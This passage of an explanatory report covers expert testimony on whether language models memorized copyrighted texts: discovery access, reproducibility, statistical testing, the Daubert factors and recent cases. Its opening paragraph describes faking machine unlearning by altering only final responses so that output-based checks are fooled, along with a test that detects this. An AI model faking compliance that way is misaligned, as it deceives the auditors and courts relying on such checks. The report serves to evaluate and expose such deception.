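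*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) considers a provider that fakes unlearning by adjusting only the model's final responses. These fakes fooled output-based checks about 97% of the time. The paper's own test compares activations before and after unlearning, with retained data as a control, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes. However, the test requires access to the original model, and it detects whether the model's internal processing of the data changed in the expected way. Zhang and colleagues say of a similar comparison that a change in activations doesn't guarantee erasure, since other kinds of training can also cause it.

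No internal method can yet certify that a language model doesn't contain a text. Some removal methods come with mathematical guarantees. They either limit how much of the model has to be retrained or include a proof that the altered model is close to a retrained one. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues explain that researchers developed nearly all of these methods for simpler systems, such as image classifiers, and that the methods typically require a special training process from the start. Meta can't apply them now to a model like Llama 3 405B, which it trained in the ordinary way.

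## Writing an expert opinion and defending it

An expert's access to the model limits which methods they can use. A novelist's expert may start with only a chatbot subscription, while the developer's expert has the weights, the training data and the computers to run the model.

### Getting access

| Method | What the expert needs |
|---|---|
| Extraction by sampling | Permission to send many prompts and keep the outputs |
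| Matched comparison of probabilities | Token probabilities for texts that the expert chooses |
| Activation patching, circuits and probes | The weights, and software that can read and change activations |
| Gradient-based localization and loss curvature | The weights, gradients and a sample of ordinary text |
| Influence functions | The weights, gradients and training corpus; MAGIC also needs the starting weights and the order of the data |
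| Text matching | A searchable training corpus, but no model |
| Membership inference | Outputs or token probabilities, and comparison texts from outside the training data |

Anyone with the weights and enough memory can compute gradients, so a party that obtains the weights doesn't need to ask for gradients separately.

According to Cen and colleagues, developers resist disclosure by arguing that the other side hasn't shown why it needs the material, and that trade secrets, users' privacy or cost rule out disclosure anyway. The claimant often can't show the need without already having the material. One way around this is an extraction result from the public product, which the claimant can get without the developer's cooperation.

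Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A party with limited access to a model might compensate with better documentation and enough computing power for systematic tests. That seems right for measuring reproduction, but an expert still needs access to a model's activations to patch them, however good the documentation is.

Claimants have obtained considerable discovery from OpenAI. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that in *Tremblay*, a case brought by book authors, the court ordered the company to produce a complete training dataset under a security protocol. In the New York Times case, the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code under secure conditions. But in *Kadrey*, the court limited what Meta had to produce because the raw data was "massive compared to the datasets actually used."

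OpenAI also gave the Times and the Daily News two virtual machines (computers that exist only as software) for searching its training data. Partway through the search, the programs and results on one machine disappeared. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machine. The Times said it had spent more than 150 hours gathering the evidence. An expert who works on an opponent's computers should copy the results elsewhere every day, if the court's confidentiality order allows it.

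The newspapers next asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements about its data. Cen and colleagues report that the search now appears to rely on the newspapers' web addresses and on six-word sequences from their articles. Such a search can miss paraphrases, as well as copies on other websites that quote only short fragments. A six-word match is enough to find an article worth checking in a training corpus, but it is far too short to show that a model memorized the article.

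In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had misrepresented its ability to search its training datasets. Earlier, a court had ordered OpenAI to keep its output logs, including chats that users had deleted, and OpenAI (2025) later objected to orders that it produce 20 million conversations.

Developers make similar demands of claimants. OpenAI asked for the prompts and outputs behind an exhibit in the Times's complaint, and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a magistrate judge in an unrelated case ordered disclosure of the AI prompts behind an expert's work, and that the plaintiff objected that the rules on expert disclosure don't cover them. However that objection is decided, an expert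 should keep every prompt and output, including those from failed attempts.

### Making the test repeatable

A second expert should be able to run the same test and get the same answer. For that, the first expert has to record:

- the weights file and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes
- the tokenizer, and any hidden instructions that the product adds to a prompt
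- the numerical precision, hardware, software versions and number of prompts in each batch
- the decoding rule and all its settings, including the random seed
- the code that cleans the texts and counts matches

An outside expert can't compute a hash of a commercial chatbot's weights. The best substitute is to record the exact version name and the date, and to ask the developer early on to preserve that version. The expert should also turn off web search and any memory of earlier chats, since either could supply the text.

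Numerical precision can affect a model's output because computers round numbers. A common 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Different chips and batch sizes change the order. If two tokens are almost tied, greedy decoding may pick one on the first machine and the other on the second, and the text after that point may have little in common.

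Probabilities are less fragile than greedy output, but they can become too small for the computer to represent. The smallest positive number in another 16-bit format is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so a passage with a probability of $10^{-27}$ would come out as zero. The expert should therefore use higher precision for this step and add logarithms instead of multiplying:

$$\log P(\text{passage}) = \sum_{t=1}^{50} \log P(\text{token}_t)$$

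Running part of the test on a second machine shows how many passages cross the threshold because of rounding alone. A more heavily rounded public version of the model needs its own control scores.

Even "word" needs a definition. The limit of fifty in *Kadrey* counted both words and punctuation marks, according to Mondaq's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Cooper found that the software behind *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* splits "don't" in two, so its five-word matches can contain fewer than five ordinary words. The released code also shows that GPT-4o was told to use every sentence of the plot summary in order. That instruction makes it more likely that a match came from the prompt, but the paper doesn't mention it. The written method for the DNA program FST also left out something that mattered.

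### An invented case: 2,000 passages from one novel

Suppose an expert has a model's token probabilities and wants to know whether it memorized a long novel. The expert cuts the book into 2,000 non-overlapping passages of 100 tokens, about 150,000 words in all, so that no sentence counts twice. The controls are 999 passages from comparable novels published after the model's training. At a 1% false-positive rate, a passage is flagged if it scores above the tenth-highest control.

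The test that Cooper and colleagues designed limits false positives only for each passage on its own, so if the model had memorized none of the novel, about 20 passages would still pass:

$$2000 \times 0.01 = 20$$

Suppose 23 passages pass. If the passages were independent and the false-positive rate were exactly 1%, a model that had memorized nothing would produce 23 or more about 28% of the time. Some of the 23 may really be memorized, but nothing in the count suggests it. Running the test again wouldn't help, because the model would give the same passages the same probabilities. The expert could write:

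> I tested 2,000 passages, and 23 passed. I would expect about 20 to pass if the model had memorized none of them. This result is therefore not good evidence that the model memorized any of the novel, but it does not rule out that the model memorized some of it.

Now suppose 140 pass. Chance alone would practically never produce so many, but the expert still has to deal with two complications.

All 2,000 passages share one threshold, which is only a rough estimate because it is based on 999 controls. The true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%, which means about 10 to 34 false hits. Even if there were 34, more than 100 hits would still need an explanation.

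The passages also share an author. If this author writes more predictably than the control authors, false hits will come in large numbers. The expert can check by running the whole test on unseen novels and counting the hits in each. If 20 such novels give between 5 and 40 hits, the 140 stands out, but if one of them gives 150, it doesn't. Assuming the check goes well, the expert could write:

> I tested 2,000 passages and 140 passed. I would expect about 20 to pass by chance. In my opinion, the model has memorized parts of this novel, probably including more than 100 of the 140 passages. I expect about one in seven of the 140 to be false hits, but I cannot tell from this count which ones.

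A claimant usually wants to point to particular passages, so the expert must correct for multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of tests. With 2,000 passages, limiting the chance of even one false claim to at most 5% means that each passage has to pass at 0.05/2,000, or one in 40,000. That requires at least 39,999 controls.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates a few false claims but limits their expected share. The expert sorts the passages from the lowest p-value to the highest and finds the longest list whose last entry, number $k$, satisfies

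$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{2000} \times 0.05$$

Suppose 90 of the 140 passages beat every control, which gives each a p-value of 0.001. The limit for a list of 90 is 0.00225, so all 90 qualify. By chance, only about two passages in 2,000 would beat every control. The expert could then write:

> The appendix lists 90 passages that I conclude the model memorized. I expect about two of them to be mistakes.

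None of these sentences says that a user could obtain the text.

If an expert tested each of the 499 songs in *Concord* once at the 1% level, about five would pass by chance even if the model had stored none of them. Tests that the expert runs but doesn't report also raise the risk of a false positive. Someone who tries ten independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has about a 40% chance of getting at least one. The expert should choose one main analysis before seeing any scores and report the others. For a claim about a circuit, the expert should report the share of defensible settings that support it, as Mahale proposes.

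### The methods against the *Daubert* factors

| Factor | Reproduction | Internal mechanism | Attribution by influence | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Strong: anyone with the model can run it on unseen texts | Partial: others can repeat an intervention, but nobody knows the true location of an ordinary memorized text | Partial: retraining checks it, but only on small models | Strong where training records are public; weak where they are secret |
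| Peer review and publication | Strong for extraction; the conformal test dates only from 2026 | Many studies, mostly of small models | Many studies, few of them on models of commercial size | Many studies, though some detected differences in date or subject instead |
| Error rate | Good: matched controls limit false positives, but the rate of misses is unknown | Poor: no study has measured false alarms on equally predictable unseen text | Poor for large models: agreement with retraining fell to about 0.2 over one small model's whole training run | Measurable but discouraging: tests find few members when false positives are rare |
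| Standards | Partial: fifty tokens is the usual minimum, but experts still choose the controls | Poor: defensible settings led to nine different statements about one behavior | Poor: approximations differ and can give different rankings | Poor: no agreed way to choose comparison texts |
| General acceptance | Strong for long near-verbatim output; less settled for very improbable passages | Accepted for research, but not as proof that a text is stored | Accepted as an estimate of influence, but not as a list of sources | Accepted for research; doubtful as sufficient evidence in court |

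It would be hard to justify admitting a circuit as proof that a model has stored a text when nobody knows how often the same method finds a circuit for text the model never saw. Evidence that the model can reproduce the text has by far the strongest case for admission, but only if the expert ran the controls. Without them, a similarity score belongs with the weaker methods.

### When an internal finding adds something

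Suppose the expert in the invented case also finds an internal marker that appears when the model processes the 90 listed passages. The marker supports the reproduction result only if it is more common in memorized passages than in unmemorized ones that score just as high. The relevant figure is

$$\frac{P(\text{marker} \mid \text{memorized, high score})}{P(\text{marker} \mid \text{not memorized, high score})}$$

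If the marker appears in 80% of memorized passages and 4% of equally predictable unseen ones, the ratio is 20, and finding the marker makes the odds of memorization 20 times higher. A marker that only reflected the model's confidence would appear equally often in both, say in 80% of each, so the ratio would be 1 and finding it would not change the odds. For the markers studied so far, nobody has measured how often they appear in equally predictable unseen passages.

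A validated marker would be most useful where reproduction leaves doubt, for example because the match is too short to rule out coincidence or because there are no good controls, as with the old Sherlock Holmes stories. An intervention could also help. If switching off a few components stopped the model from reproducing the disputed passage but didn't affect equally predictable text, the developer would find it harder to argue that the model was only composing ordinary English. The expert would have to choose those components using other texts, and show that switching off the same number of random components didn't have the same effect.

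If a model has recited several thousand words of a novel, a colored diagram of its layers makes the claim that it stored the text look more scientific without making it more probable. A developer's diagram that shows no sign of the text does the same for the opposite claim. Under Rule 403, a US judge may exclude relevant evidence when the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value, and a diagram with no known error rate is a good candidate for exclusion.

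### The chatbot in the Mosaic case

In *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, book authors are suing Databricks and MosaicML, and MosaicML has admitted downloading Books3. A US court is about to consider whether to exclude an expert witness who, the defendants say, asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorized works and then parroted its answers. According to Mealey's *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (2026), they argue that this doesn't make him an expert, given the limitations of language models.

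The authors answered in August that the witness is an expert in training and using language models and easily meets a low bar for admissibility. They say his use of a language model for testing is no reason to exclude his opinion that the defendants' model memorizes authors' styles and works, according to Mealey's *Authors* (2026). His method is called "LLM-as-judge" in the headline, the field's term for having one model grade texts.

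The court had not ruled by early December. Judge Charles Breyer had moved the hearing from October 30 to December 18, 2026, when it will be held by video. It will cover motions to exclude two witnesses, Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley, and both sides' requests for summary judgment, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). Mealey's doesn't name the witness who used the chatbot.

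The authors' reply doesn't fully address the issue, because Rule 702 requires a reliable method as well as a qualified witness. Whether the method was reliable depends largely on what the witness asked ChatGPT to do. If he asked whether the other model had memorized a book, the answer is worthless, since ChatGPT can't examine that model's weights. If he gave it pairs of texts and asked how similar they were, he was using ChatGPT as a measuring instrument and could have tested its accuracy. He would have needed pairs with known answers, including outputs about novels the other model never saw, and would have had to hide those answers from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT wrongly reported copying in 5% of the pairs involving unseen novels, it would give 100 false hits in 2,000 such pairs.

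ChatGPT is an odd choice for measuring verbatim copying. An ordinary program can count matching words and gives the same answer every time, while ChatGPT may grade a passage differently because it recognizes a famous novel. A chatbot makes more sense for judging style, but copyright doesn't protect style, so that part of the opinion may not be relevant to the dispute.

The witness will also have to specify which model he tested. The defendants argued that the complaint alleged copying only during the early development of DBRX, a Databricks language model, and not in its actual training. Judge Breyer refused to dismiss the case on that ground, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*.

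In *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a case about medical billing, the plaintiff learned only at a deposition that their own expert had used ChatGPT to help write his report and hadn't checked it. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) describes the report as apparently full of misquotations. The plaintiff's side tried to replace him, and the defendants asked the court to exclude him and award costs.

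### How litigants quote research

Experts also rely on published studies, and lawyers on both sides have misread them. Carlini complains about a filing that said researchers had generated 175 million images and found only 109 copies or near-copies of training images. His team had generated 500 images for each of 350,000 training images. He says the 109 should be compared with the 350,000, which changes the rate from about one in 1.6 million to one in 3,200.

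Even the corrected figure doesn't measure how often the model infringes copyright. Carlini and his co-authors were looking for private information, such as people's faces, and counted only near-exact matches because they wanted a minimum nobody could dispute. He suspects a search designed for copyright might have found much more. He also objects to the opposite use of the paper by Getty's side. They cited it accurately as showing that Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduces training images, but the researchers had found no Getty images among the ones it reproduced.

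In a case about GitHub Copilot, a program that writes code, the plaintiffs cited another of Carlini's papers to show that larger models memorize more. The paper didn't persuade the court, partly because the study didn't concern the plaintiffs' code. Carlini agrees with the court and advises lawyers to collect their own evidence about the model in dispute.

The prospective plaintiffs who wanted to cite *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* ran a similar risk. Cooper warns that a finding about memorization or extraction doesn't by itself show that the output could replace the book in the market, which is a separate question in a fair use case. An expert who cites such a paper should check its controls and rely only on the result that fits the claim.

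### Interests and cross-examination

Cooper also writes that a growing share of this research comes from people with a personal stake in the lawsuits, and regards disclosure of funding and possible conflicts of interest as a bare minimum. US federal rules require an expert's report to state the expert's pay for the case, publications from the past ten years and testimony from the past four, but not who funded the expert's research. The opposing lawyer can ask about that funding, so it is better to disclose it in the report.

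Researchers whose studies an expert cites can also have an interest in the outcome. The conformal test has two co-authors who work at Google, which sells language models. Tuhin Chakrabarty, one of the researchers behind *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* according to IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence After Claiming ChatGPT Can Output Near-Verbatim Copies*, also co-wrote a paper on market "dilution". OpenAI has asked a court to strike that paper and an expert report based on it. These interests don't make the results wrong or change the conformal test's arithmetic, but they may influence the choice of controls, which involves judgment.

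In the invented case, the developer's lawyer would probably pick one of the 140 passages and ask whether the expert is sure that the model memorized it. For a passage outside the list of 90, the right answer is no. The lawyer might then ask how many control passages the expert removed and why. If the expert removed twelve because they quoted older poems, the expert can hand over the list, but removing them after seeing their scores would be a serious problem.

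The claimant's lawyer can question the developer's expert just as hard about what the method may have missed. An expert who found nothing should be able to say how many passages the same method found in a book that the model is known to have memorized. If nobody has run that test, the negative result is very weak evidence.

Opposing experts can avoid much of the dispute over test results by agreeing on the model version, controls and scoring before either runs the test. They may still disagree about what the results mean, but the judge won't have to decide whose numbers are right. In *Kadrey*, neither side's expert could get the model to reproduce more than fifty words from the plaintiffs' books, so the judge could treat that limit as a fact.
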